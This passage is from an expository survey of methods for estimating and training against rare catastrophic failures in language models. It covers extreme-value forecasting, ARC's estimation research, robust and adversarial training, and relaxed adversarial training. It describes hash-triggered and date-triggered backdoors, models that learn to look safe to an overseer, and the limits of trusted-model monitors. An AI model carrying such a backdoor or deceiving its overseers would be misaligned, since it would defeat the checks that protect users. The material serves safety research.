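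Researchers have since built test distributions for language models by altering the models. Angell and colleagues shift a model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers more often, then weight those answers by how likely the original model was to produce them. They choose the altered model they expect to give the lowest variance from a family of candidates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* changes the model's parameters instead. Language models suit this approach because they assign a probability to every possible answer, so testers can calculate the weights exactly.

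### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Researchers can also use those probabilities to measure how close a model came to failing. Suppose the pharmacy's agent samples its answers and has a 1% chance of approving a dangerous dose for one order. It will probably pass a single trial, even though the 1% probability shows that it could fail.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, base a forecast on such warnings. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model's answer shows some unwanted behaviour. Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among n queries. They want to estimate Q(n) for an n much larger than the number of queries they can test.

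They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that describes the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the one named after Gumbel, for which

−ln(−ln Q(n)) = a × ln n + b

for large n. They estimate a and b from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and extend the line.

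Suppose the line gives a Q(n) of 0.00005 for 100 queries and 0.007 for 1,000, so that −ln Q(n) falls from about 10 to about 5. If −ln Q(n) halves again with each further tenfold increase in n, the forecast for Q(n) is 0.08 for 10,000 queries and 0.29 for 100,000. A model that looked safe on 1,000 queries would then probably receive a query in deployment that often makes it misbehave.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using up to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of up to 90,000 would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250.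 Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

Jones and colleagues found that the overall risk can be high even if no single query is very dangerous. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The experiments covered deployments at most a thousand times larger than the test and drew the queries for both from the same distribution. The method also works only if failures become gradually more likely as queries become riskier. A backdoor triggered by a single secret reference number would not affect the ten highest probabilities, because every other order would look safe. The method also does not work for an agent that always gives the same answer to the same order, because each order then has an elicitation probability of 0 or 1.

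### A test with known answers

Wu and Hilton studied this deterministic case in small language models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs from eight simple distributions, such as strings of English words or fragments of Python code, choosing each token independently. They counted it as a failure when the model ranked one particular token as the most likely to come next, and they picked tokens for which this happened with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

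The researchers found the true probabilities by brute force, running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs per distribution. The methods they tested were allowed only 65,536 runs, so random sampling would almost never produce the chosen token.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. One estimates how much each input token raises the target token's score and gives higher probability to tokens that raise it more, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time where the target's score is high, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. Both methods tilt P exponentially by a score, as the KL adversary tilted it by cost.

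The other two methods never need to find an input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a normal curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail. The other, quadratic logit decomposition, uses the model's activations just before the model computes its scores. It splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and assumes they are also independent, so the first part of any sample can be combined with the second part of any other. With 65,536 samples, this gives about 4.3 billion combinations, and sorting the samples makes it possible to quickly count the combinations that produce the target.

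Both importance-sampling methods did better than quadratic logit decomposition, which did better than the normal curve. The normal curve was barely better than giving the same answer for every token. Importance sampling with separate positions worked best on the smaller models, and importance sampling with a random walk worked best on the larger ones.

This ranking depends partly on how one scores an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton measure error as t − ln t − 1, where t is the true probability divided by the estimate. An estimate ten times too low has an error of 6.7, one ten times too high has an error of 1.4, and an estimate of zero has an infinite error. Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's results with a formula fitted to the true probabilities.

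Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would know the true probabilities in practice. They repeated the comparison with a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero and does not adjust the estimates. For the rarest tokens, the importance-sampling methods often failed to find any successful input and returned zero. Quadratic logit decomposition avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens, apparently because the two parts of an activation are not really independent.

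Parulekar and Liu also introduce a method that approaches a rare event in stages. It starts with random activations and keeps only those close enough to producing the target token to pass a threshold. It then copies these, changes the copies at random without letting them drop below the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimated probability is the product of the fractions kept at each stage. If each stage keeps one in ten, nine stages are enough to reach a probability of one in a billion.

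The new method overestimated about as often as it underestimated, and it did best in the one-layer and four-layer models when both kinds of error counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, quadratic logit decomposition could beat it by erring high. The pharmacy should probably prefer a method that errs high, because an underestimate could lead to patients being poisoned, while an overestimate would mostly waste the panel's time. The new method can also be badly wrong when its fitted distribution of activations has the wrong tails, which happened with one of the eight input distributions.

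The models are small and the failures very simple. Wu and Hilton note that a developer worried about a single token could just block it, while the failures that matter probably involve long outputs or interaction with the outside world.

### Estimating without a failing input

The Alignment Research Center thinks that methods that depend on finding failures will eventually stop working, even though they currently do best. The clearest case is a backdoor hidden with a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Suppose the pharmacy's backdoored agent stores only a hash of the secret reference number and compares it with the hash of each order's number. No feasible search would find an order that triggers the backdoor, but someone who understood the comparison inside the agent could immediately tell that about one reference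 number in 2¹²⁸ would match.

Understanding a model's structure can also help when no one has hidden anything in it. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so observing it would take about 10¹⁸ samples. Estimating the probability of each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, and multiplying the three estimates gives the probability of the catastrophe. This estimate depends on the conditions being independent. If one hidden cause produced all three, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher.

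Estimation methods could make it easier to test for triggers such as a future date. To test a model that misbehaves when it infers that the year is 2032, Hilton suggests writing fictional news articles set in that year and randomising unpredictable details, such as the president's name, so that a few of the articles might trigger the misbehaviour. If three parts of the model each check one detail, and the model misbehaves when all three checks pass, an estimation method could detect the danger from that structure without testers having to find those articles.

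The estimate would not have to be precise. The Alignment Research Center expects that a model that sometimes decides to cause a catastrophe would cause one far more often than a harmless model would by accident. A method could therefore be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two models.

The Center's simplest proposal approximates the distribution of activations at each layer of a network with a normal distribution. It uses each approximation to calculate the best one for the next layer, until it reaches the output. The Center considers this approach flawed because it discards information about how the network computed each value. Suppose a network computes the same complicated yes-or-no function twice and checks that the answers agree. They always do, but a method that treats the answers as independent coin tosses estimates a 50% chance of agreement.

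A more basic obstacle is that some probabilities are too hard to compute. Accurately estimating the average output of an arbitrary function is at least NP-hard, even if each output is easy to calculate. The Center responds that a reasonable guess may be enough. For example, a logical formula might require 100 conditions to hold at once, each true for seven-eighths of random inputs. Treating the conditions as independent gives a probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or about 1.6 in a million. This estimate is sensible for a randomly chosen formula, but it could be badly wrong if someone chose the formula so that many inputs satisfy it.

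Training chooses a network's parameters in much the same way, so treating a trained network as random would give a very inaccurate estimate. But the information used to choose the parameters must have been available during training, and the Center hopes to collect it then and use it to improve the estimate.

Even a perfect estimate will miss a danger if the test distribution gives no probability to the input that triggers it. For example, a model might cause a catastrophe only when given the solution to a cryptographic puzzle that its developers cannot solve but that someone might later solve. Developers also need a way to recognise a catastrophe. The Center's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action, but a stronger model might be able to take harmful actions that the weaker one has no chance of recognising. False alarms could also be more common than real catastrophes,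 which would make a harmless model look dangerous.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center summed up its hopes in a conjecture called the matching sampling principle. Roughly, the conjecture is that every neural network has an explanation that lets an algorithm estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The algorithm must deduce its estimate from the network's structure. The explanation can be at most a constant factor longer than the network's list of parameters, and it may be as incomprehensible to people as the network itself.

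The Center has no formal definition of deduction here, but *Competing with sampling* gives an example of an inference that deduction excludes. Suppose an algorithm tries 100 of a network's 2ⁿ possible inputs and gets the output 1 every time, although its explanation suggests an average of 0. A sampler would conclude that the average is about 1. A deductive algorithm may raise its estimate only to 100/2ⁿ, because it has found no reason why the other inputs would also give 1.

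Because an explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, a stronger version of the conjecture is that an algorithm can find one in about the time it takes to train the network. Running it would roughly double the cost of training, which the Center considers a small expense if it avoids a catastrophe.

Matching random sampling is a weak goal for rare failures if accuracy is measured in the usual way, by squared error. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* points out that always guessing zero gives a tiny squared error. For the pharmacy's agent, that error is p², or 10⁻¹². A random test of 10,000 orders has an expected squared error of about p/n, or 10⁻¹⁰, which is a hundred times larger. Sampling becomes more accurate than the guess only after a million orders. An algorithm could therefore match sampling on a small budget without providing any information about p. The Center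 hopes that an algorithm able to match sampling on every network would greatly outperform it on trained networks, because they have so much structure to exploit. This is plausible, but it doesn't follow from the conjecture.

The proven results so far concern random problems. By late 2025 the Center had a method competitive with sampling for estimating the probability that a random input satisfies many randomly chosen linear conditions at once. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended the work to networks with several layers and random, untrained weights.

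Wu and colleagues' algorithm describes the activations at each layer by their cumulants, a series of statistics that starts with the means and covariances and goes on to measures of how far the distribution is from normal. It calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. Including more of them makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computing. For a network with n neurons in each layer, they prove that the best version reaches a given small error in about 1/n of the time sampling needs, ignoring constant factors. The proof requires polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, the algorithms were in some cases more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

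Their advantage on random networks grew as the event became rarer, which is what an estimate of catastrophic failures would need. But Hilton said in 2025 that trained networks would be much harder, because an algorithm has to find all the structure that training has put there, and that the Center had not shown that its approach works for realistic language models. In 2026 the Center opened a public contest to improve its algorithms, again for random networks. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a longer-term plan to make such an estimator robust against manipulation and then train models until their estimated rate of catastrophe is acceptably low.

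## Training against the worst case

A failure that occurs once in a million orders has almost no effect on ordinary training, because fixing it barely changes the average loss. Distributionally robust optimisation trains a model on the worst distribution near P. Adversarial training searches for inputs on which the model fails and trains on those. We begin with a bounded loss and an adversary that can only reweight situations, then allow the adversary to move inputs or write new ones.

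### One round of robust training

Robust training is a loop. The algorithm computes the model's loss on every training example, gives more weight to the examples with high losses, updates the model to reduce the weighted average, and computes the losses again. The weights are the density ratios that the worst-case adversary would choose. For a chi-square radius r they rise in a straight line with the loss:

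weight = 1 + √r × (loss − average loss) / (standard deviation of the losses)

The formula holds as long as no weight comes out negative.

Suppose the pharmacy's agent learns from only four orders. Its loss on an order is −ln of the probability it gave to the right answer, so a loss of 0.9 means a probability of 41%. The radius is 0.36.

| Order | Loss | Weight | Loss after the update | Next weight |
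|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.30 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 1.71 |
| Plain average | 0.40 | | 0.425 | |
| Weighted average | 0.58 | | 0.51 | |

We made up the losses after the update, but they show a typical trade-off. The agent got better at the fourth order and slightly worse at the others. The plain average loss rose, so the update made the agent worse by the measure ordinary training uses, but the worst-case loss within the radius fell from 0.58 to 0.51. In the next round, the third order also gets extra weight.

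The weights can stay fixed during the update. The adversary has already chosen the best weights, so a small change to them would not affect the worst-case loss to first order.

### Better tails at some cost to the average

Duchi and Namkoong tested this kind of training on three real tasks. In the first, they replaced up to 10% of a set of 60,000 handwritten digits with typewritten ones, without marking which were typewritten. Their largest chi-square radius was 100 in the units used here, enough for an adversary to put all the weight on the worst 1% of examples. The table gives the error on new typewritten digits.

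| Typewritten share of training set | Ordinary training | Robust training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.35% | 16.78% |
| 0.1% | 12.14% | 10.40% |
| 1% | 6.01% | 5.18% |
| 10% | 2.10% | 0.61% |

Robust training lowered accuracy on handwritten digits by at most 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points. It helped most on some of the hardest digits. With 1.67% typewritten digits in the training data, it cut the error on typewritten nines from 9.35% to 4.13%. But the first two rows show that adding just 60 typewritten digits to ordinary training helped far more than switching to robust training without them.

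The second task was to predict violent crime rates from 122 facts about each community. Robust training greatly reduced the largest errors, while the median error stayed about the same or rose slightly. In the third, a classifier named the breed of a dog in a photograph and was counted correct if the right breed was among its top five guesses. Accuracy on the hardest of the 120 breeds rose from 3% to 17%. Average accuracy also rose, from 28% to 38%, which the theory doesn't predict. Duchi and Namkoong suspect that the robust objective also reduced overfitting, so this experiment is weaker evidence about reweighting itself.

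Protecting against larger shifts also takes more data, because the result depends on rarer examples. In Duchi and Namkoong's analysis, for divergences of order 2 or higher, the estimation error shrinks roughly like 1/√n with n training examples, so halving it takes four times as much data. At order 1.5, which allows the probability of rare events to grow more, the error shrinks like 1/n^(1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much.

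### Why the robust classifier can be the ordinary one

*Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2018) considers classifiers whose answers are either right or wrong, and an adversary that may reweight situations freely within an f-divergence radius. It proves that if one classifier has a lower error rate than another under P, the first also has a lower worst-case error rate, unless the worst case has already reached 100%. Minimising the worst-case error therefore selects the same classifier as minimising the ordinary error.

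The reason is that the worst failure rate, by the earlier formulas, depends only on p and the radius, and rises with p. It doesn't matter where the failures lie, because a free adversary can find them anywhere. The two pharmacy agents that fail equally often on different drugs therefore have the same worst case, even though the contract with the arthritis clinic harms only one of them.

In practice, training minimises a smooth loss because a count of mistakes is hard to optimise, but this doesn't remove the problem. Hu and colleagues show that ordinary training with some steeper loss could reach any solution that robust training reaches. The steeper loss penalises large errors more heavily, which makes the model more sensitive to outliers. If P is known perfectly and any classifier is allowed, robust training can again arrive at the one that makes the fewest mistakes under P.

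The theorem is compatible with Duchi and Namkoong's results on typewritten digits. A steeper loss can shift a limited model's fit toward one group of hard examples and improve accuracy on that group. But under the theorem, a model cannot have a lower worst-case error over all reweightings without also having a lower ordinary error.

The result may not hold under different assumptions. If some failures are worse than others, two agents with the same failure rate can have different worst cases. The same is true if the adversary moves inputs, because the worst case then depends on how far the inputs are from failures. Hu and colleagues instead restrict the adversary to reweighting whole groups of situations, which someone who knows what might change chooses in advance.

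Suppose 10% of the pharmacy's orders are for patients who have had cancer, and compare two agents.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate for patients who have had cancer | 1.2% | 10% |
| Error rate for everyone else | 1.2% | 0% |
| Average error rate | 1.2% | 1.0% |
| Worst case, any reweighting, chi-square 0.01 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| Worst case, whole groups only, chi-square 0.01 | 1.2% | 1.3% |
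| Error rate on the worse group | 1.2% | 10% |

Agent B looks better under P and under free reweighting, but Agent A is better if the realistic danger is a change in the number of patients who have had cancer.

Hu and colleagues tried both kinds of training on eight datasets. Free reweighting raised the average error on all eight, though only slightly on some. On a letter-recognition task, ordinary training had an average error of 14.3%, which rose to 36.6% under the worst allowed change in class frequencies. Training against changes in whole classes reduced the worst-case error to 22.5% but increased the average error to 19.3%.

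### Training on the worst named group

An adversary that can choose any mixture of the groups does best by putting all the weight on the group with the highest average loss. Training then aims to minimise the loss of whichever group is currently worst. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested this with large neural networks on three tasks where a misleading pattern holds for most of the data.

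In the first, Waterbirds, a network had to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Most waterbirds appeared against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed one on land. In CelebA, it had to recognise blond hair, and 1,387 of the 162,770 pictures showed blond men. In MultiNLI, it had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Words such as "never" usually meant a contradiction. The smallest group had 1,521 of the 206,175 examples.

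| Accuracy on new examples | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average | 97.3% | 94.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, worst group | 60.0% | 41.1% | 65.7% |
| Group training, worst group | 76.9% | 41.1% | 66.4% |
| Group training stopped early, average | 93.2% | 91.8% | 81.4% |
| Group training stopped early, worst group | 86.0% | 88.3% | 77.7% |

Group training alone made a clear difference only on Waterbirds. The networks were large enough to fit almost every training example, including those in the rare groups. The worst group's training loss therefore ended close to zero under either method, and the networks made mistakes only on new examples.

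Stopping early kept the networks from fitting all the training data, so better accuracy on one group came with worse accuracy on another. Ordinary training then did poorly on the rare groups, with worst-group accuracy of only 6.7% on Waterbirds and 25.0% on CelebA, while group training kept accuracy on those groups higher. On these two picture tasks, a strong penalty on large network parameters had a similar effect to early stopping. Compared with ordinary training run to the end, group training with early stopping lowered average accuracy by 1.1 to 4.1 points and raised worst-group accuracy by 12 to 47 points.

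These gains are large, but the groups were much more common than one in a million, and the researchers knew which pattern was misleading. A training set of one million of the pharmacy's orders would contain about one that the agent wrongly approves. Developers could define the group as arthritis patients with past cancer whose orders mistakenly specify daily doses only if they already suspected the failure.

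### What the weights cannot do

Reweighting without named groups is unreliable because a high loss can come from a wrong label as well as from a real failure. Suppose one training label in a thousand is wrong, while the agent makes a dangerous mistake on one order in a million. The loss is high when the agent judges a mislabelled order correctly, so among the examples that gain weight, mislabelled orders outnumber real failures by about a thousand to one. Training harder on the mislabelled orders teaches the agent to repeat the labellers' mistakes.

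Large networks cause another difficulty, because weighting some examples more heavily can lose its effect as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how often a network answered "dog", but after 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had almost disappeared. On an average test picture, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on the answer.

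A short calculation suggests why. Once a network classifies an example correctly by a wide margin s, its usual training loss is close to e^(−s). Weighting the example by 256 changes this loss to e^(−(s − 5.5)), the same as reducing the margin by 5.5. That matters when margins are small, but training can keep increasing all the margins by scaling up the network's parameters, so the fixed difference of 5.5 matters less and less. In simple linear models, the boundary eventually depends only on where the nearest examples lie, not on how heavily they are weighted.

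A penalty on large parameters stops this growth, and Byrd and Lipton found that it restored some of the effect of the importance weights. The weights' effect then depends on the strength of an unrelated penalty, which is awkward for developers. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) give a theory of why the effect fades in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, and a small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), found the same pattern.

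A more basic limit is that the weights apply only to examples in the training set, so they can't increase the loss from a failure that doesn't appear there. A training set of 10,000 orders would almost certainly include none that the agent wrongly approves, and then no choice of radius could give that failure any weight.

### Moving the training examples

An adversary who can change inputs can create examples that aren't in the training set. In 2017 Aman Sinha, Duchi, Namkoong and another colleague proposed a version of robust training based on Wasserstein distance. For each training example x, the algorithm looks for a nearby x′ with a high loss, subtracting a penalty of γ times the squared distance between them. It then updates the model on x′ instead of x.

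This gives a bound on the loss after a shift. If Q can be made from P by moving inputs an average squared distance of at most r, then

expected loss under Q ≤ γr + average over x of max over x′ of [loss(x′) − γ d(x′, x)²]

This holds because when an input moves from x to x′, its new loss is at most the maximum in the formula plus the penalty for the move, and the average penalty is at most γr.

For example, suppose the loss rises by 2 for every unit that an input moves in one direction, and γ is 10. For a move of length m, the rise in loss minus the penalty is 2m − 10m², which reaches its maximum of 0.1 at m = 0.1. With r = 0.01, the term γr adds another 0.1, so the expected loss can rise by at most 0.2. An adversary can reach this bound by moving every input by 0.1.

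The search for x′ is reliable only when γ is large compared with the curvature of the loss, because there is then a single peak, which the algorithm can reach by following the slope. A large γ allows only short moves, so the guarantee covers only small shifts. The guarantee also requires a smooth loss. The agent that ignores decimal points behaves perfectly at 70 kilograms and fails at 70.001, but the loss has no slope at 70 that would lead the search to the failure. Duchi and Namkoong acknowledge that Wasserstein methods have the advantage of reaching inputs outside the training data, but note that they are computationally difficult except in restricted cases.

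For text, even the idea of a small change is doubtful, as replacing "weekly" with "daily" showed. An alternative is to let the adversary write anything a person would recognise as a failure.

### Trying to eliminate injuries from stories

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, did this at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They wanted to avoid even a single catastrophic failure in use, and they chose a harmless stand-in for a catastrophe. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth, and a second model, the classifier, had to block any continuation that introduced a physical injury. A failure was any such continuation that the classifier let through.

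The researchers first trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled snippets from fan fiction, then attacked it in three rounds and retrained it after each. In the first round, contractors wrote descriptions of injuries that the classifier missed. In the second, another language model paraphrased these examples. In the third, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier and suggested replacements that would lower its estimated probability of injury.

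The researchers set the classifier to block any continuation with more than about a 0.2% estimated chance of containing an injury. This threshold rejected roughly a quarter of the harmless continuations, but the system could write another, and people judged the final text almost as good as unfiltered text.

The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. In a test of 100,033 snippets, the original classifier and the fully trained one each missed two of the 2,447 injuries. With so few misses, one classifier's true miss rate could still be several times the other's. Much of the reliability comes from the cautious threshold, which the original classifier already had.

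The attacks showed more of a change. The table gives the average time contractors needed to find a new failure, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Original classifier | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes (16 to 24) | 44 minutes (31 to 67) |
| With the tool | 13 minutes (12 to 14) | 26 minutes (24 to 29) |

The remaining failures also seemed less blatant, although this judgement came from one researcher, who rated ten snippets for each classifier without knowing which classifier they belonged to. One of the original classifier's failures was an exchange about a character who had lost a hand. The worst of the final classifier's ten only implied that someone's father had died.

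### How much the story experiment showed

Redwood first presented the project as progress towards making advanced AI reliable. Critics replied that doubling a contractor's time from 13 to 26 minutes was a small gain for a method meant to rule out catastrophes. Turning 13 minutes into a working year would take about 13 doublings, and one critic suspected that the first was the easiest.

There was also a dispute about how much the attack tool helped. In a direct comparison, contractors with the tool found failures only one and a half to two times as fast as those without it. Redwood estimated that finding a failure would cost about $10,000 by random sampling and $8 for a contractor with the tool. That gap mostly reflects the advantage of looking for failures on purpose.

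The researchers later agreed that their announcement had been too positive and that the project had fallen well short of its goal. One of them found a blatant failure after only about 40 minutes with the tool. In it, a character's eyes exploded and he died instantly, but the classifier gave this a 0.10% chance of containing an injury. At an ordinary 50% threshold, the classifier would have passed more than 99% of the held-out examples from the third round, although people had labelled about two-thirds of them as containing injuries.

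The researchers suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style. Contractors reused tactics that worked, and because they were trying to push the classifier's estimate as low as possible, they tended to write borderline injuries. The classifier was updated only once during the third round, so contractors had little pressure to try new tactics. It was also a small model that often misunderstood stories. The researchers therefore did not consider the experiment good evidence that adversarial training cannot work.

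Ziegler and colleagues also tested each classifier on failures found in the others. The final classifier blocked most examples written against earlier versions, so it had done more than memorise individual sentences. But the examples that got past the final classifier got past the earlier ones almost as often. These failures had probably been there from the start, and were neither found nor removed in three rounds of training.

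Later work on Go programs and on the quantum error decoder from 2025 supports the same conclusion, since new attackers beat models that had learned to resist the old ones. The evidence suggests that adversarial training usually removes the failures it finds and some similar ones, but none of these experiments shows that it removes kinds of failure that the search did not find.

### Three routes to worst-case reliability

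Paul Christiano, who proposed the Redwood project, had described this weakness in 2018. If finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, a year of searching finds about the first 24, and a thousand times as much computing finds only ten more. The outside world has far more time and variety than any training process, so it will eventually produce failures the developers missed.

Christiano saw adversarial training as one of three approaches that might work together. Another is verification, an attempt to prove that no input makes the model fail. This requires a precise definition of failure. The pharmacy could write a formal rule against daily methotrexate for arthritis, but not one that covers every dangerous approval. Christiano suggested that a slow, trusted model might be used in place of the missing rule, although someone would have to establish that the slow model was reliable.

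The remaining route is transparency, which means understanding the model's internal computations well enough to predict when it will fail. Christiano was most hopeful about using it against malign failures, where a model competently pursues a harmful aim rather than simply making a mistake. He argued that training can make a part of the model competent only if that part is active during training. The parts that produce a competent harmful act should therefore be active on training data, even if the conditions that would lead them to cause harm never occur there.

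He also warned that if developers repeatedly use transparency to find problems and train them away, they may be left with a model whose problems they can't see. He thought it safer to treat a visible catastrophic tendency as a near miss and rethink the project.

### Searching for a description instead of an input

Adversarial training can't use a failing input that nobody can produce yet, such as one containing the solution to an unsolved cryptographic puzzle. Christiano suggested relaxing the adversary's task so that it only has to describe such an input, and Evan Hubinger developed this into a proposal called relaxed adversarial training in 2019. The adversary offers a description, such as "an order dated 2030 or later". An overseer then estimates how likely the model is to meet an input that fits the description, and how likely it is to behave unacceptably if it does. Training penalises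 the model by

probability of meeting the description × probability of unacceptable behaviour given the description

Suppose the overseer thinks that 20% of the agent's future orders will come from 2030 or later, and that the agent would dangerously approve 5% of those. The penalty is then 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. If an order containing the solution to the puzzle has a probability of one in 100,000, and the agent would almost certainly misbehave on it, the penalty is only about 0.00001. The adversary looks for the description with the highest penalty, so it favors dangers that are both likely and severe.

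Each penalty is at most the total probability of unacceptable behaviour, because a description may cover only some of the failures. A low penalty is reassuring only if the adversary has searched well and the overseer's estimates are accurate. The adversary could offer the description "any input on which the model fails", but the overseer would then have to estimate the failure rate without help.

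The overseer can't test the model on inputs that nobody can write, so it has to reason from the model's internal workings. Hubinger proposed a person assisted by copies of the model as the overseer, hoping that together they would know everything the model knows. He concluded that the plan depends mainly on transparency. A safe model must exist, and training must be able to find one whose safety the overseer can confirm.

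One objection is that training against the overseer's judgement might produce a model that only looks safe to the overseer. Hubinger agreed that this was a main concern. He answered that the overseer needs to catch the model before it learns to deceive, and suggested using an earlier, trusted version to inspect later ones. If the trusted version finds unacceptable behaviour, the developers return to the last version without that behaviour and train differently from there. This works only if the model changes slowly enough between inspections that the trusted version can still understand it.

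## What a reliability guarantee can promise

A test on P measures only p, so any guarantee about q needs an assumption about how far Q can be from P. We again assume that every failure does the same bounded harm. We begin with an adversary who can change how often each order appears but cannot change the orders themselves.

### From a clean test to a promise

Suppose the panel finds no dangerous approvals in three million independent orders. Then, with 95% confidence, p is at most one in a million. The pharmacy chooses a measure of shift and a radius, and puts one in a million into the worst-case formula for that measure. Because the worst-case q rises with p, the resulting bound on q also holds with 95% confidence, provided the real shift stays inside the radius.

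| Allowed shift | Bound on q | Dangerous approvals, at most |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 0.01 nats | 0.0016 | 16 a day |
| Chi-square divergence, 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 a day |
| Total variation, 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 a day |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 0.000002 | one every 50 days |

The same test supports four guarantees that differ by a factor of up to 5,000. When the shift is measured in total variation, more testing would hardly help, because the bound stays above 0.01 no matter how small p is.

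The pharmacy can also start with a limit on q and solve for p. Suppose a contract requires q to be at most one in 10,000, which still allows one dangerous approval a day. The next table gives the largest p that satisfies the contract and the number of clean orders needed to show that p is that low.

| Allowed shift | Largest acceptable p | Clean orders needed |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, 0.01 nats | 1.4 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 2 × 10⁴⁸ |
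| Chi-square divergence, 0.01 | 0.00000098 | 3.1 million |
| Total variation, 0.01 | none | no number is enough |
| Density ratio at most 2 | 0.00005 | 60,000 |

With q at 0.0001, the KL equation requires ln(q/p) to be about 101, so p has to be e¹⁰¹ times smaller than q. At 10,000 orders a day, the test would take about 6 × 10⁴¹ years. Under the same KL radius, a promise of one in 1,000 would need a p of 1.7 × 10⁻⁸, and testing it would take 49 years of clean orders. A test that long is barely imaginable, but no sampling test can support a promise ten times stricter. The evidence for that promise would have to come from somewhere else, such as a proof about the agent.

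Whether this is a reason to avoid KL divergence depends on who causes the shift. The backdoored agent that approves any order with one secret reference number has a p of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Someone who knows the number could break the promise by putting it on one or two orders a day, which would keep the KL divergence at about 0.01 nats. The KL bound is appropriate when such a person is a concern. But it is far too pessimistic for ordinary changes in the pharmacy's business, because none of them would make one kind of order 10⁴⁴ times more frequent.

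Shrinking the radius doesn't solve the problem, because three million clean orders support a promised failure rate of one in 10,000 only up to a KL radius of 0.00036 nats, and the contract with the arthritis clinic had a divergence of 0.0059. Capping the density ratio at 2 gives the most attractive promise in the table, but that contract raised the density ratio of the failing orders to 1,000.

### Where the radius comes from

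In much of the work on distributionally robust optimisation, the radius allows for sampling error. Kuhn and colleagues describe how it can shrink to zero as data accumulate, because the sample comes to resemble the distribution that produced it. A radius chosen this way gives no protection when the distribution itself changes, as it may at a new clinic or in next year's orders, because more data from the old distribution doesn't make the new one any more like it.

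Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, call the choice of measure and radius a longstanding problem. They propose looking for variation within the existing data, because future data could plausibly shift as much as current data already vary. Their method searches for regions that hold at least a chosen share of the data and where a model does unusually badly. A region might be all inputs that fall in a certain range along one direction. They then pick a radius large enough to protect against a future in which every input comes from such a region. They call the method heuristic, and it can't find very rare failures. If each region must hold at least 1% of orders, the pharmacy's one-in-a-million failures would barely change any region's average.

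Measuring the distance to Q directly is also hard. *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) says that estimating f-divergences from data is difficult in practice and largely an open problem. Two samples of raw orders may share no orders even if P and Q are identical, so any estimate depends on a model of which orders count as similar. Simplifying the orders first makes the comparison possible but can hide the change that matters.

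It is also much easier to prove from data that a shift is large than that it is small. If methotrexate goes from 1% to 3% of orders, the total variation distance is at least 0.02, apart from sampling error. But an unchanged share does not limit how large the distance could be, because something else may have changed.

Sometimes the pharmacy can enforce a radius instead of estimating it. Because it knows who sends each order, it can limit new clinics to one in 100,000 of the orders the agent handles and have pharmacists check the rest of their orders. Whatever those clinics send, q is then at most 0.000001 + 0.00001, or 11 in a million. This bound covers even kinds of order that never appeared in P. It assumes that the existing clinics keep sending the same mix, and it no longer applies once someone updates the agent. A safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough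 for a particular use, could state these conditions next to the number.

### What monitoring can miss

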